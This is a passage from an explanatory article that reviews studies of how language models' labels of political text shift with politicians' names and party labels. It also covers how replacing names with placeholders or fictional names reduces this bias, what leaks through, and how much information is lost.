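Some models reacted to the mention of almost any party. Llama 2-7B and Falcon3-7B became more favourable to motions from every Spanish party, while Mistral-7B became less favourable to motions from nearly every Norwegian party. The index compares each attributed motion with an unattributed one, so it counts this general reaction as bias for or against each party. A tester can remove the general reaction by subtracting one party's index from another's.

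In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, an experiment conducted before Spain's general election of November 29, 2026, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judge social media posts while playing a range of invented people. Naming the centre-left prime minister Pedro Sánchez or the conservative leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo as the author lowered support for identical posts by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, while naming Vox's Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19. About half of the drop for Abascal would therefore have occurred with any of the three names.

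A party's name might be legitimate evidence of a motion's purpose, as it can be for the vague manifesto statements that Vallejo Vera and Driggers used. But it should matter less for motions, because the action requested of the government is generally the same whoever proposes the motion.

### Whether newer models do the same

Most of the models in the two name-swap and voting studies date from 2023 and 2024. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is a much larger audit that covers 16 models, the newest from April 2025. It contains about 1.9 billion data points, 784 million of which concern politicians and the rest countries and companies. The researchers put 984 politicians' names into 4,150 sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, using four versions of the prompt. Predictions about the same politician are not independent, so they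 averaged them for each politician before testing for significance, which makes the sample size for politicians 984.

The audit also used sentences generated by GPT-5.1, about 1,000 for each of four tasks. Each sentence had an X in place of the name and wording meant to make the correct label clear. For example, one begins "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties", and its intended label is "conflict of interest". The models had to label sentiment and misconduct, rate leadership, and decide whether a policy served the public good, populism or lobbyists. For the sentiment task, the team compared politicians' scores on the generated sentences with their scores on real MAD-TSC sentences. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 across seven models and three languages, so the generated sentences seem to be a good substitute for real ones.

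The scoring has three steps. First, the researchers take the probability the model gives to each label and compute an expected value. If "positive" counts 3, "neutral" 2 and "negative" 1, and the model gives them 20%, 50% and 30%, the expected value is 1.9. This captures changes too small to alter the final label. Second, they compare that value with the values for all other politicians in the same sentence:

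δ = (value for this name − average for all names) / standard deviation across names

If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the politician in this example gets −1. Third, they average δ over all sentences and tasks.

| Politician | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.55 |
| Alexei Navalny | +0.50 |
| Joe Biden | +0.37 |
| Marine Le Pen | −0.52 |
| Silvio Berlusconi | −0.63 |
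| Donald Trump | −0.87 |

Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians averaged +0.040, while right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052. The gap is about 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019, a nearly identical gap.

The ideological gap depended on the task. When models classified the intent behind a policy, far-right politicians averaged −0.131, compared with +0.017 for everyone else. When models rated leadership, the far right scored slightly higher, at +0.017 compared with −0.003. A team that rates leadership can't assume it will find the same bias as a team that monitors sentiment.

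The audit scores are not comparable with the 2025 scores, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the effect within each sentence. A politician who is one standard deviation below average gets −1 both in a sentence where changing the name hardly affects the model's probabilities and in one where it affects them a great deal. A model can have scores far from zero because it ranks politicians in the same order every time, even if few of its labels change. Trump's −0.87 means that he ranked near the bottom very consistently, but it doesn't measure how many sentences about him the model would mislabel.

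The same caution applies to the audit's comparisons between models, which pool politicians with countries and companies. The average absolute score was 0.203 in English and less than 0.09 in Russian and Chinese. It was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones. These results agree with the 2025 study, which looked at the labels themselves, so the effects of language and size are probably real.

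The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. In the audit, Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces bias from 0.432 to 0.346, but the effect size they report is negligible by their own standard. They also give the same two figures for a different quantity, the variation between languages.

Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models scored slightly higher than Qwen 2.5 models of the same size, 0.217 against 0.182. The difference is again negligible by the audit's standard, but the bias did not fade between the two generations. Whether it has faded since is uncertain, because the audit includes no closed models such as GPT or Gemini and nothing released after April 2025. Finding out how biased a current model is requires running the test on it. The full audit took about 100 hours on graphics processors per model, and testing one task in one language would take only a small part of that.

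### Where the test can mislead

The results depend on the prompt. When Elbouanani and colleagues tested Mistral-7B in Arabic, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.38 with no worked examples in the prompt, 0.24 with six and 0.53 with nine. They chose nine examples because that prompt was the most accurate overall. Asking for numbers instead of words did not improve accuracy, and the overall pattern of bias remained similar.

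Chen and colleagues also reworded their prompts, for instance by replacing "for" and "against" with "agree" and "disagree" or reversing their order. The smaller models changed some of their votes, the GPT models rarely did, and the pattern across parties stayed nearly the same. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend less on wording than its size does. To check whether a correction has worked, a tester should use the same prompt before and after it.

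A more specific flaw in the 2025 study's nine worked examples is that several name real politicians. Le Pen is the target of one, labelled "negative", and Merkel is the target of three, two labelled "negative" and one "positive". Every "negative" example is thus about a politician of the centre right or far right, so the prompt itself may have pushed the models towards the bias the team was measuring. The effect is likely to be strongest for Le Pen, because each model saw her name next to "negative" just before labelling a sentence about her.

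The audit allows a rough check, since its worked examples replaced the names with X and half of its prompts had no examples. The right and far right still scored lower, and Le Pen was still among the five lowest-rated politicians, so named examples can't explain the whole result. But she scored below Trump in 2025 and well above him in the audit. This change is consistent with the example having lowered her earlier score, although the new tasks and models could also explain it.

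Gender also complicates the comparison, because men make up 75% of the politicians in the 2025 study and 90% of those on the far right. If models favour women's names, the far right will score lower simply because more of its politicians are men. In the audit, women are 23% of the left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians and 13% of the right-wing and far-right ones. With the audit's gender gap of 0.094, that difference would produce an ideological gap of about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the 0.092 that the audit found. This estimate assumes that the gender gap is the same across the spectrum, but even if it isn't, gender is unlikely to account for most of the ideological gap. Swapping a man for a woman also changes the pronouns, and in some languages the verbs and adjectives, so the cleanest comparisons are between politicians of the same gender.

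For less famous politicians, the models may be responding to the first name. In the audit, the pairs treated most similarly included two Polish politicians called Piotr and two called Jacek, often with more similar scores than members of the same party. A test with mostly obscure names could therefore find plenty of inconsistency that has little to do with political bias. A test with only famous names would mix ideology with personal reputation.

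Accuracy is probably the least reliable figure in the 2025 study. Human annotators labeled the sentences as newspapers printed them, with the original names, and may have relied on what they knew about those people. The label stays the same when the tester inserts another name, so a model can be marked wrong for ignoring a reputation that influenced the annotators. Inconsistency and the directional score avoid this problem because they only compare the model's answers with each other.

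GPT-5.1 generated the audit's sentences, so none was originally about a particular politician, but their labels are the ones GPT-5.1 was told to aim for. The models matched those labels fairly well on sentiment, with an average F1 of 0.77, but poorly on leadership, at 0.47. If the wording alone settled the answer, the models should have matched the labels more closely. Some leadership sentences may be ambiguous enough to justify a model's use of information about the politician from its training, which would make part of the measured bias defensible.

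The choice of test sentences also matters. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested seven models on classifying political stances and found that accuracy varied much more with the dataset than with the model or prompt. Accuracy also fell when the target of a statement was ambiguous. A company that monitors radio interviews should therefore build its test from interview transcripts, because results from European newspaper sentences may not carry over.

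## How to replace names, and how much bias that removes

Operators who use someone else's model can't change the associations it has learned with politicians' names, but they can replace the names before giving it the text. The substitute can be a fictional name, a placeholder or a vague phrase. Name replacement works with any model, but some of the bias can return if the software misses a surname or the substitute is poorly chosen.

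### Replacing the names step by step

Suppose a media-monitoring company wants to know how this invented passage treats the senator: "Senator Helen Marsh rejected the offer on Monday. Marsh said her party would never accept it, and Tom Reed, who had drafted it, called her a coward."

The company first has to find every mention of a person. A named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations, can find most of them, but it makes mistakes. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, used one that found just over 91% of the items it was meant to find. If it missed names at random, an article that mentions a politician three times would still have the real name in at least one place about a quarter of the time. A company that follows a known set of politicians can catch more mentions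 by also searching for a list of their names, nicknames and social media handles.

Yeste and colleagues similarly replaced the names of Spanish party leaders and their parties, along with campaign hashtags and user handles, before their experiment on those leaders. They then dropped every post in which a name had survived or too little text remained, which left 7,299 of 7,625 posts. A monitoring company can't drop articles, so someone would have to check those cases by hand. Parts of names can also appear inside other words, such as "Merkozy", a joint nickname for Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy.

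Next, the software links the mentions of the same person, here "Helen Marsh", "Marsh" and "her". Matching surnames usually works, but fails for politicians who share one, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton. The software then uses a single substitute for each person throughout the text.

The new name has to fit the grammar. Marsh needs a woman's name because the passage says "her". In Russian, past-tense verbs also show gender, and surname endings change with the surname's role in the sentence, so a simple find-and-replace would produce errors. The new name also must not belong to anyone else in the article.

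Titles and party labels can also identify a politician, so the company has to decide which ones to replace. "Senator" can stay because it fits many people, but "IMF director" fits only one person at a time. The company can replace such a title with a broader description, such as "the head of an international organisation", and a party's name with "the party". Each replacement removes a clue to the person's identity but may also remove information the model needs. Yeste and colleagues kept the names of politicians other than the three leaders, because replacing those too would have left many posts with little meaning, especially ones about corruption. Elbouanani and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding sentences with a unique title or event, such as one about "IMF director Christine Lagarde", so their results come from sentences that are easier to anonymise than most news articles.

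The model now reads: "Senator Anna Keller rejected the offer on Monday. Keller said her party would never accept it, and Paul Winter, who had drafted it, called her a coward." The company asks for the sentiment towards Anna Keller. If the prompt includes worked examples, the company should replace the names in those too, as Deußer and colleagues did. Telling the model about the replacement seems pointless. When Deußer and colleagues added a short or long notice that the text was anonymised, GPT-4o mini did no better on the three benchmarks they tried.

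Finally, the company restores the names. For a sentiment label, it only has to record the answer under Helen Marsh. For a summary, it needs a table matching each substitute to the real name, and a program that also recognises shortened forms such as "Ms Keller". *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a privacy tool that does all this on the user's own device. It keeps two copies of each conversation, one with the real names for the user and one with the substitutes for the model. Chat systems usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so if the tool kept only the user's copy, the real names would reach the model on the next turn.

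### What to put in place of a name

The substitutes differ in how much they tell the model about who did what. This is how each would change "Tom Reed called Helen Marsh a coward":

| Substitute | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One generic token | PERSON called PERSON a coward. | The model can't tell the two people apart. |
| Numbered placeholders | PERSON-1 called PERSON-2 a coward. | The text no longer reads like ordinary prose. |
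| Pronouns or vague phrases | A politician called her a coward. | It may be unclear who "her" is. |
| Fictional names | Paul Winter called Anna Keller a coward. | The new names have associations of their own. |

Before chat assistants were common, researchers were already replacing names with generic tokens to make political text analysis fairer. For *Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection*, Dayanik and Padó (2020) trained a version of BERT, a small language model from Google, to find political claims in 959 German newspaper articles about the 2015 immigration debate. A claim is a statement that someone wants or opposes a particular action. The model found 78.0% of the claims by people who made more than three claims, but 74.5% of those by people who made one. It had apparently learned to treat a familiar name as a sign of a claim.

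Dayanik and Padó then replaced every person's name with the same placeholder and trained the model again. It now found 80.3% of the claims by people who appeared once, and 81.4% when they masked personal pronouns as well. For the people who appeared most often, the figure fell by less than a point. Overall performance hardly changed. For example, only the masked models found a call for charity and dialogue by Christian Behr, a church superintendent in Dresden. They also did slightly better on articles about a different debate, over nuclear energy after the Fukushima disaster.

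This bias worked against obscure people rather than a political side. The names were also masked before training, so the model could learn to work without them. An operator who masks names in the input to an already trained model doesn't get that advantage.

Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, compared two kinds of placeholder. They trained RoBERTa-base to classify whether US presidents had answered interviewers' questions clearly, ambiguously or not at all. One version was trained on text with the real names, another on text with the same token in place of every name, and the third on text with numbered placeholders that kept people distinct. They trained each version three times and scored it on macro-F1, which gives the three kinds of answer equal weight.

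| Names in the text | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 0.585 | 0.013 |
| One generic token | 0.570 | 0.006 |
| Numbered placeholders | 0.566 | 0.016 |

Scores for the two placeholders differ by 0.004, far less than they vary from run to run, so there is no sign that numbering helped. Masking may have lowered accuracy slightly, but this is uncertain because the test set has only 308 answers, 23 of them in the rarest category, and a handful of answers can move the score. Sage and Greco add that their software detected names imperfectly and matched them in a fairly simple way. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether masking made the model fairer to any president.

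Deußer and colleagues did find that substitutes that kept people and places distinct clearly beat a single marker such as REDACTED. They tested GPT-4o mini on medical questions, multi-step reasoning puzzles and questions about supplied documents. The puzzles and documents were long, which may explain why the distinction mattered more here than in the presidents' interviews. It should also matter for target-oriented sentiment classification, where the model has to tell the people in a sentence apart to grade the right one. A company that uses placeholders should therefore number them.

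Anyone replacing names should also test the exact wording of the replacement. *What is in a name?* (2025) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare the meanings of texts. Deleting names worked slightly better than replacing them with placeholders, and even using "CHARACTER_1" instead of "CHAR_A" could affect the embeddings.

Pronouns and vague phrases read more naturally, but they can change how the model interprets a sentence. Maab, Hassan and Haider, in *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (2026), had GPT-4o rewrite sentences from US news so that "Democrats", for example, became "they" or "a certain group". They then asked other models whether each sentence was biased, and whether it leaned left, right or centre. With Qwen-14B, only about 3% of the bias labels changed, but 18% to 20% of the political labels did. When the rewrite hid the first-named target, accuracy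 on the political labels fell by about 2 to 5 percentage points in three of the four models and rose in the fourth. Some of the changes in political labels are probably reasonable, because an attack on "a certain group" reveals much less about the writer's politics than an attack on Democrats.

Fictional names keep people distinct and leave the sentence looking normal. Jathanna compared realistic invented details with labels such as PERSON on 1,123 queries, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The invented details scored 94.85% and the labels 81.59%. But BERTScore doesn't measure accuracy, and one name will resemble another more than it resembles a label. The result makes fictional names a sensible first choice, but it can't show that they reduce political bias.

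### The experiment with fictional names

Elbouanani and colleagues tested that directly. For each of their 1,319 politicians, they gave GPT-4 the person's gender, birth year and country and asked for a realistic name to match. They told GPT-4 not to use real names, but the list of names to avoid included only those GPT-4 had already invented. The researchers then put the fictional names into the same 450 sentences and compared each model's answers in each language with its answers for the real politicians.

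Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases, but the paper shows both only in a chart, without the values. The figure of one half comes from CEA-List, which says that replacing politicians' names can cut political bias in half "without affecting performance". CEA-List doesn't give the numbers behind that figure or say whether the reduction was similar for every model and language. The accuracy gain is weak evidence, because people labelled the sentences with their original names. But there was no sign that the models understood the sentences any worse with the names replaced.

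The gaps between political groups shrank more than inconsistency did. In another chart, most of the differences in average sentiment between the groups' fictional counterparts, from far left to far right, have disappeared. The gaps could shrink more because changes of label in opposite directions cancel out in an average, while inconsistency counts every change. Much of the remaining inconsistency therefore didn't favour any political side.

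Some of the change in a model's answers after a name swap may be ordinary instability. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about hypothetical conflicts between two countries, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and had Claude Opus 4.5 score how unevenly each model treated the countries, from 0 to 15. Rewording only the opening sentence of the prompt produced noticeably different answers. Swapping two countries that were fictional, or real but without a recent conflict, added 0.57 points beyond the effect of rewording, compared with 1.24 for countries in conflict or tension. So a model can react to a change of name even when the names have little political meaning.

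In the politicians experiment, every real name had its own fictional counterpart from the same country. That was necessary for comparing the groups, but an operator doesn't have to copy it. A company could use one woman's name and one man's name for everybody. Two politicians of the same gender would then get the same label for the same sentence, provided that nothing else in the text differed. The drawback is that a German name may look strange in an article about the Spanish parliament, and a model might react to that. (Averaging the answers over several names is another option.)

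### What bias remained

Elbouanani and colleagues report that answers for fictional women's names averaged +0.03 and those for fictional men's names averaged −0.01. They also report that Russian and other non-Western fictional names, which often replaced the names of politicians on the far left or far right, scored lower than the rest.

The gender gap of 0.04 is equivalent to changing the label by one step in 18 of the 450 sentences. The gap could explain only a small difference between political groups. A group that is half women would average +0.01, and the far right, whose politicians are 10% women, would average −0.006.

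The second pattern is less clear than the description suggests. The paper's list of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring fictional names fits a penalty for Eastern European men better than a penalty for everyone outside the West. Eight of the ten lowest are Russian, Ukrainian or Hungarian, including three men called Vladimir and two called Boris. Nine of the ten highest are women's names. The ten also include Miyu Hoshikawa, Anushri Desai and Shanvika Mehta, so the models evidently didn't mark down non-Western names in general.

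The gender averages are also hard to reconcile with this list. The tenth-highest name scored +0.0312, so if all the women's names averaged about +0.03, most of them must have scored just below +0.0312. This is possible, but the averages may instead come from a different selection of models or languages.

Either way, the fictional names differed far less than the real ones:

| Names | High score | Low score | Distance |
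|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, including historical figures | Giovanni Falcone, +0.14 | Adolf Hitler, −0.81 | 0.95 |
| Real politicians of recent decades | Jacinda Ardern, +0.12 | Nick Griffin, −0.36 | 0.48 |
| Fictional names | Talita Ribeiro, +0.036 | János Sárközi and Vladimir Antonov, −0.057 | 0.093 |

The second row is the fairest comparison for a news-monitoring company, because such a company rarely has to grade sentences about Hitler. The distance in that row is about five times as large as for the fictional names. The lowest fictional score is equivalent to lowering the label by one step in about 26 of the 450 sentences, and Griffin's score is equivalent to doing so in 162. These scores are extremes, so they don't show how much a typical politician gained from the replacement.

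### Screening the new names

Several of the lowest-scoring fictional names resemble those of real politicians. János Sárközi's surname is close to that of Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president, whose father was Hungarian. Reginald Tyndall shares a surname with John Tyndall, who founded the far-right British National Party. Vladimir is the first name of both Putin and Lenin. Boris Gromov is the name of a real Soviet general who later governed the Moscow region for 12 years.

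These resemblances might explain the low scores, but this isn't proven. Anushri Desai is one of the highest-scoring names, even though it shares a surname with a former Indian prime minister. The Russian names might score badly just because they are Russian. In their discussion of limitations, Elbouanani and colleagues suggest checking that the first and last names aren't politically charged.

A company could start by comparing each possible replacement name with the names of politicians in a database such as Wikidata. It should check first names and surnames separately and allow for different spellings, because an exact search for "Sárközi" wouldn't find "Sarkozy". It could also ask the model who the person is, and reject the name if the model describes a real politician.

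The company should then run a name-swap test on the remaining candidates in the model it plans to use. It can put each name into a few hundred sentences and keep the names whose average score is close to the whole group's. If the limit is 0.02, for instance, a name can shift the label by a net nine steps at most in 450 sentences. The company should also check the inconsistency across the names it keeps, not just their averages. It then needs to repeat the test on new sentences, since some names will have passed the first round by luck. Each new version of the model also needs a new test because its associations may be different.

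Intuition is a poor substitute for this test, as the fictional countries in Abboud and colleagues' experiment show. Of the answers that favoured either Aurelia or Ferrum, 76% favoured Aurelia. The researchers suggest that the sound or meaning of the names may play a role, and *ferrum* is Latin for iron. But answers about Lumina and Tenebris, whose names suggest light and darkness, favoured each country almost equally often.

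### Whether politics caused the bias

The fictional names kept each politician's gender, birth year and country, yet most of the gaps between political groups disappeared. Those three attributes therefore can't have caused most of the gaps, so something else the models associated with the real people must have. This is narrower than what Elbouanani and colleagues conclude, which is that the experiment confirms political attributes as the primary source of bias.

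Replacing Donald Trump's name removes associations with his party and views, but also with his fame, his television career and his two impeachments. A model might give him lower labels because it associates him with the Republican right, or because his name often appeared near words such as "impeached" and "lawsuit" in the training text. The fictional name removes both associations at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

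Joseph Stalin's low score among the real names already suggested that reputation itself matters. The researchers say the control experiment shows that political bias occurs for people who appear often in the training data, so on their reading, fame is part of the explanation.

Inconsistency is also a problem for the claim. If about half of the inconsistency remained when the names belonged to nobody, then politics, fame and scandal together account for only about the other half. The term "primary source" is fair for the gaps between political groups, if it covers everything the models associate with the person, but too strong for all the variation between names.

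Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment with Austrian manifestos gives better evidence that politics has an effect of its own. The models changed their answers when only the party label changed, and no politician's name appeared. A tester could use the same method here by giving one fictional politician a different party in each version of a sentence, so that any change in the label the model assigns would come from the party. To measure the effect of fame, a tester could compare well-known and obscure politicians from the same party. Elbouanani and colleagues had already counted how often each politician appeared in the news, so they had most of the data for this.

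Abboud and colleagues' study includes a control that is missing here: real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, alongside fictional ones. By their counts, answers favoured one side in about 51% of comparisons between fictional countries, 56% of those between real, uncontested countries, and 69% of those between countries in conflict or tension. Being real and well known thus made little difference compared with being in a dispute. It is unclear whether politicians would show the same pattern, since a famous politician usually has a more controversial record than a country like France.

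The cause of the bias affects what an operator has to remove besides the name. If the party causes most of it, a fictional senator described as a Republican may still get lower labels than one described as a Democrat. If scandals cause more of it, the operator also has to check the rest of the text for them, such as a mention of an impeachment three sentences later.

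## What name replacement leaves in and what it takes out

A mention of an impeachment can reveal who a sentence is about even after the name is replaced, but a reader may also need that fact to understand the sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues excluded such sentences from their experiment with fictional names, so in ordinary news articles name replacement probably leaves more bias and removes more meaning than it did in the experiment.

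### The sentences the experiment left out

The team excluded sentences that mentioned a unique title or event, as well as those that mentioned a relationship too specific to apply to another politician.

One rejected sentence reports that Angela Merkel will meet leaders of the Social Democratic Party on October 4 to begin negotiating a possible grand coalition. If Jacinda Ardern's name replaced Merkel's, the sentence would be absurd, because a New Zealand politician can't form a coalition with a German party. A model might then change its label because of the contradiction, regardless of what it associates with Ardern. A fictional German name avoids the contradiction, but most people who follow German politics would still guess that the sentence is about Merkel.

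In the rejected sentence about Christine Lagarde, she urges eurozone countries to carry out the agreements of a July 21 summit. Replacing "IMF director" with a vaguer title would make her harder to recognise, but readers would no longer know that the appeal came from the International Monetary Fund, one of Greece's lenders.

Some sentences that passed the filter still contained clues to the politician's identity. The team accepted one about protests from non-European countries "under Dominique Strauss-Kahn" and criticism from within "the organisation", although a well-informed reader might recognise the IMF, which Strauss-Kahn ran before Lagarde. They also accepted one about the damage to the EU's reputation from José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the president of Uzbekistan, a description that fits few people other than a senior EU official.

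The filter makes sense for measuring how models react to names, but it makes name replacement look better than it would in use. The small accuracy gain came from sentences chosen so that the person's identity mattered little, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost on ordinary text. The reduction in bias is probably overstated too, because a model that reads "IMF director Anna Keller" can still react to Lagarde. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that replacement "reduces some contextual information", but did not measure how much. A monitoring company could roughly estimate how far their results apply to its own material by running the same checks on a few hundred of its sentences and counting the rejections.

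### How often models recognise someone without a name

Finance researchers encountered identity leaks early because they hide company names for a similar reason. A model asked to predict a share price from an old headline may draw on training data about what happened to the company afterwards. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes replacing company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", and notes that related details in some headlines still identified the company.

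Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how often a language model could still identify a company from an anonymised transcript of its earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors. They first used an entity recogniser to replace names, places, numbers and dates with placeholders. GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.9% of the companies. They then tried a more thorough method. GPT-4o-mini masked the text, and a separate model tried to identify the company and the date. If it succeeded, GPT-4o-mini rephrased the text and the test ran again, for up to three rounds. Afterwards, only 9.0% of the companies were still identifiable.

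People can also be recognised after their names are removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights correctly identified between 15% and 28% of the people. The researchers then masked the remaining organisations, places and other entities in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one tested system still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews.

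Most politicians appear in far more training text than these people do, so a model should recognise them more easily. But a single news sentence contains fewer clues than a long interview. The researchers also told the models to identify the person, and a model that can do this when asked won't necessarily use the person's identity when it labels sentiment.

A text can also reveal a politician's party without revealing the politician. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) reports a model that predicted speakers' parties from their speeches with 88.6% accuracy. Politicians often mention their own party in a speech, which may have made this easier. The study also found that the model classified social democrats' speeches that mentioned "immigration" as right-wing, even when the speeches supported immigration. A sentiment classifier that made the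 same connection could treat a politician as right-wing because of the topic alone.

Telling the model not to guess the name is unreliable. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in a web search. An instruction can stop a model from stating a name without stopping the name from influencing the answer, and an operator who sees only the label "negative" can't tell whether it did.

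### What posts by Spanish party leaders gave away

Yeste and colleagues' experiment with Spanish party leaders provides the best evidence on political text. They replaced the leaders' and parties' names in posts with placeholders, then selected 1,075 of those posts that were about the economy, household costs, immigration or corruption. The model judged each post while playing 300 invented people, whose profiles described their values but not their politics.

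Each invented person judged every post on a topic four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. The researchers counted support as 1, a neutral answer as 0 and rejection as −1, and obtained 322,470 complete sets of four answers.

| Leader | Average support for the leader's own posts, with no author shown | Change in support when any post carries the leader's name |
|---|---|---|
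| Pedro Sánchez | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Alberto Núñez Feijóo | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| Santiago Abascal | −0.35 | −0.19 |

The effect of a name depended on the political leaning of the profile judging the post. Scores from left-wing profiles fell by 0.05 under Sánchez's name and by 0.29 under Abascal's, while scores from right-wing profiles fell by 0.13 and 0.07. The researchers grouped the profiles by asking the model, in a separate step, where each person stood politically. An operator can avoid these drops by hiding the author's name.

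However, hiding the names leaves a much larger difference in place, as the table's middle column shows. Sánchez's anonymous posts scored 0.82 higher than Abascal's, about nine times the difference between the effects of their names. Part of this gap comes from their choice of topics. About 54% of Abascal's posts were about corruption, compared with 5% of Sánchez's, and anonymous corruption posts averaged only −0.04, against 0.24 for all posts. The invented people may also have disagreed with what Abascal wrote. Yeste and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised him as well, but they did not test this, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

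The researchers used a keyword rule to check how many posts gave away their author's position, for example by speaking for the government, opposing it or attacking the right. The rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names, including 31% of Sánchez's posts and about 60% of each opposition leader's. The true share is higher, because the rule missed many clues. In most of his unflagged posts, Sánchez still spoke for the government without using any of the keywords, for instance by announcing how many millions "we" would spend.

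A post by Feijóo shows why the placeholders didn't help much. In it, he accuses a "POLITICAL_ACTOR" of boasting about job creation and growth while Spain trails the rest of the European Union. Anyone who follows Spanish politics will guess that the politician is the prime minister and the writer is in opposition. In posts by Feijóo and Abascal, this placeholder almost always stood for Sánchez.

The researchers kept the names of other politicians, such as José Luis Ábalos, a former minister of Sánchez's, to avoid removing too much of the posts' content. Those names gave further clues. A company that monitors corruption coverage would have the same problem, because the names that reveal which side is under attack are also needed to understand the story.

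These posts also show how a name-swap test can exaggerate bias. Showing the real author's name lowered support by 0.07 for one set of profiles and 0.09 for the other. Showing a name that the keyword rule had flagged as implausible for the post lowered it by 0.15 and 0.23. The two groups contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the model may have been reacting to a contradiction, such as Sánchez attacking his own government, and a tester would wrongly count that as bias against him.

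### What pronouns and vague phrases take away

Removing more clues reduces leaks, but it also removes information. Maab and colleagues' experiment with pronouns and vague phrases shows part of this loss. One of their sentences calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult that sets itself against Christianity. If "They" replaces the movement's name, a reader can still see that the sentence is an attack, but it is harder to tell whether it comes from the left or the right.

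With Qwen-14B, at least one of these rewrites changed the bias label for 4.4% of sentences, and the left-centre-right label for 24.7%. The researchers conclude that bias detection relies mostly on the wording, while judgements of political leaning depend heavily on the target. That is plausible, but the 4.4% is weak evidence for it, because a model that labels nearly every sentence biased will rarely change its label. Qwen-14B's precision and recall imply that it called about 92% of the original sentences biased, although only half were.

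The effect on accuracy is more informative. These are the shares of correct left-centre-right labels when the rewrite hid the first-named target:

| Model | Original sentence | Pronoun | Vague phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 45.6% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| Llama-8B | 54.0% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 33.1% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 47.9% | 44.7% | 46.2% |

Qwen-7B is the only model that improved, but it started no better than random guessing, and always answering "right" would have scored about 37%. Its improvement is therefore poor evidence that hiding the target helps. In the other three models, vague phrases hurt performance less than pronouns did, probably because "the movement" still gives the model more information than "they" does.

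Hiding the second-named target led to small gains for Llama-3B but losses of 2 to 3 points for Qwen-14B. These figures cover only sentences that name two targets, so they aren't directly comparable with the original figures.

A company that uses target-oriented sentiment classification would probably see smaller losses, because that task measures how a sentence treats someone, not the writer's political position. An insult usually remains an insult when the target's name is replaced. But if the company wants both labels from one pass over the text, replacing names would make the sentiment label fairer and the label for the writer's position less accurate.

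### Measuring the lost information

Wu and colleagues measured the loss without human labels, by testing whether a model's scores predicted a later event. In their example, a company announces 10,000 layoffs, which is another sign of trouble for a retailer close to bankruptcy but may show careful cost management at a profitable technology company. Masking the name and the number gives the model the same sentence in both cases.

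The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 earnings calls and estimate how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade each company's credit rating within 12 months. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have already learned the outcomes. It scored each call three times: in the original wording, with placeholders, and after the more thorough rewriting. A downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely when the original score was one standard deviation higher, compared with 4.7 points for the placeholder score and 4.9 points for the rewritten score. Adding either anonymous score to the original score did not significantly improve the prediction.

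The two anonymous versions lost about the same amount of information, even though GPT-4o-mini could still name two-thirds of the companies in one and fewer than a tenth in the other. An operator who uses placeholders may therefore lose almost as much information as with stronger anonymization, without getting much of the protection.

To find out how the information disappeared, the team asked the model to rate ten risk factors and quote the passage behind each rating. They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that disappeared or was replaced by a different passage, and the other 59% to passages that the model still quoted but interpreted differently. The second kind of loss could easily affect political text, because the model can interpret a sentence differently even when only the name has changed.

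However, the study concerned companies rather than politicians, and the team masked far more than names, replacing about 19% of the text with placeholders, including every number. Restoring either the numbers or the names of people and organisations recovered much more of the lost information than restoring places did, though neither recovered all of it. Replacing only politicians' names should therefore remove less information than these results suggest.

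Wu and colleagues also propose a measure that an operator can calculate for each document without waiting for an outcome:

Gap = |A/ρ − R|

R is the score for the original text and A is the score for the anonymous one, both converted to standard deviations from their averages. ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, about 0.90 in the credit data. Dividing A by ρ allows for the general weakening of the scores and leaves the change specific to that document. If an article scores 1.0 with the real names and 0.45 with fictional ones, the gap is |0.45/0.90 − 1.0| = 0.5. In the credit data, anonymous scores predicted downgrades less well for documents with a large gap.

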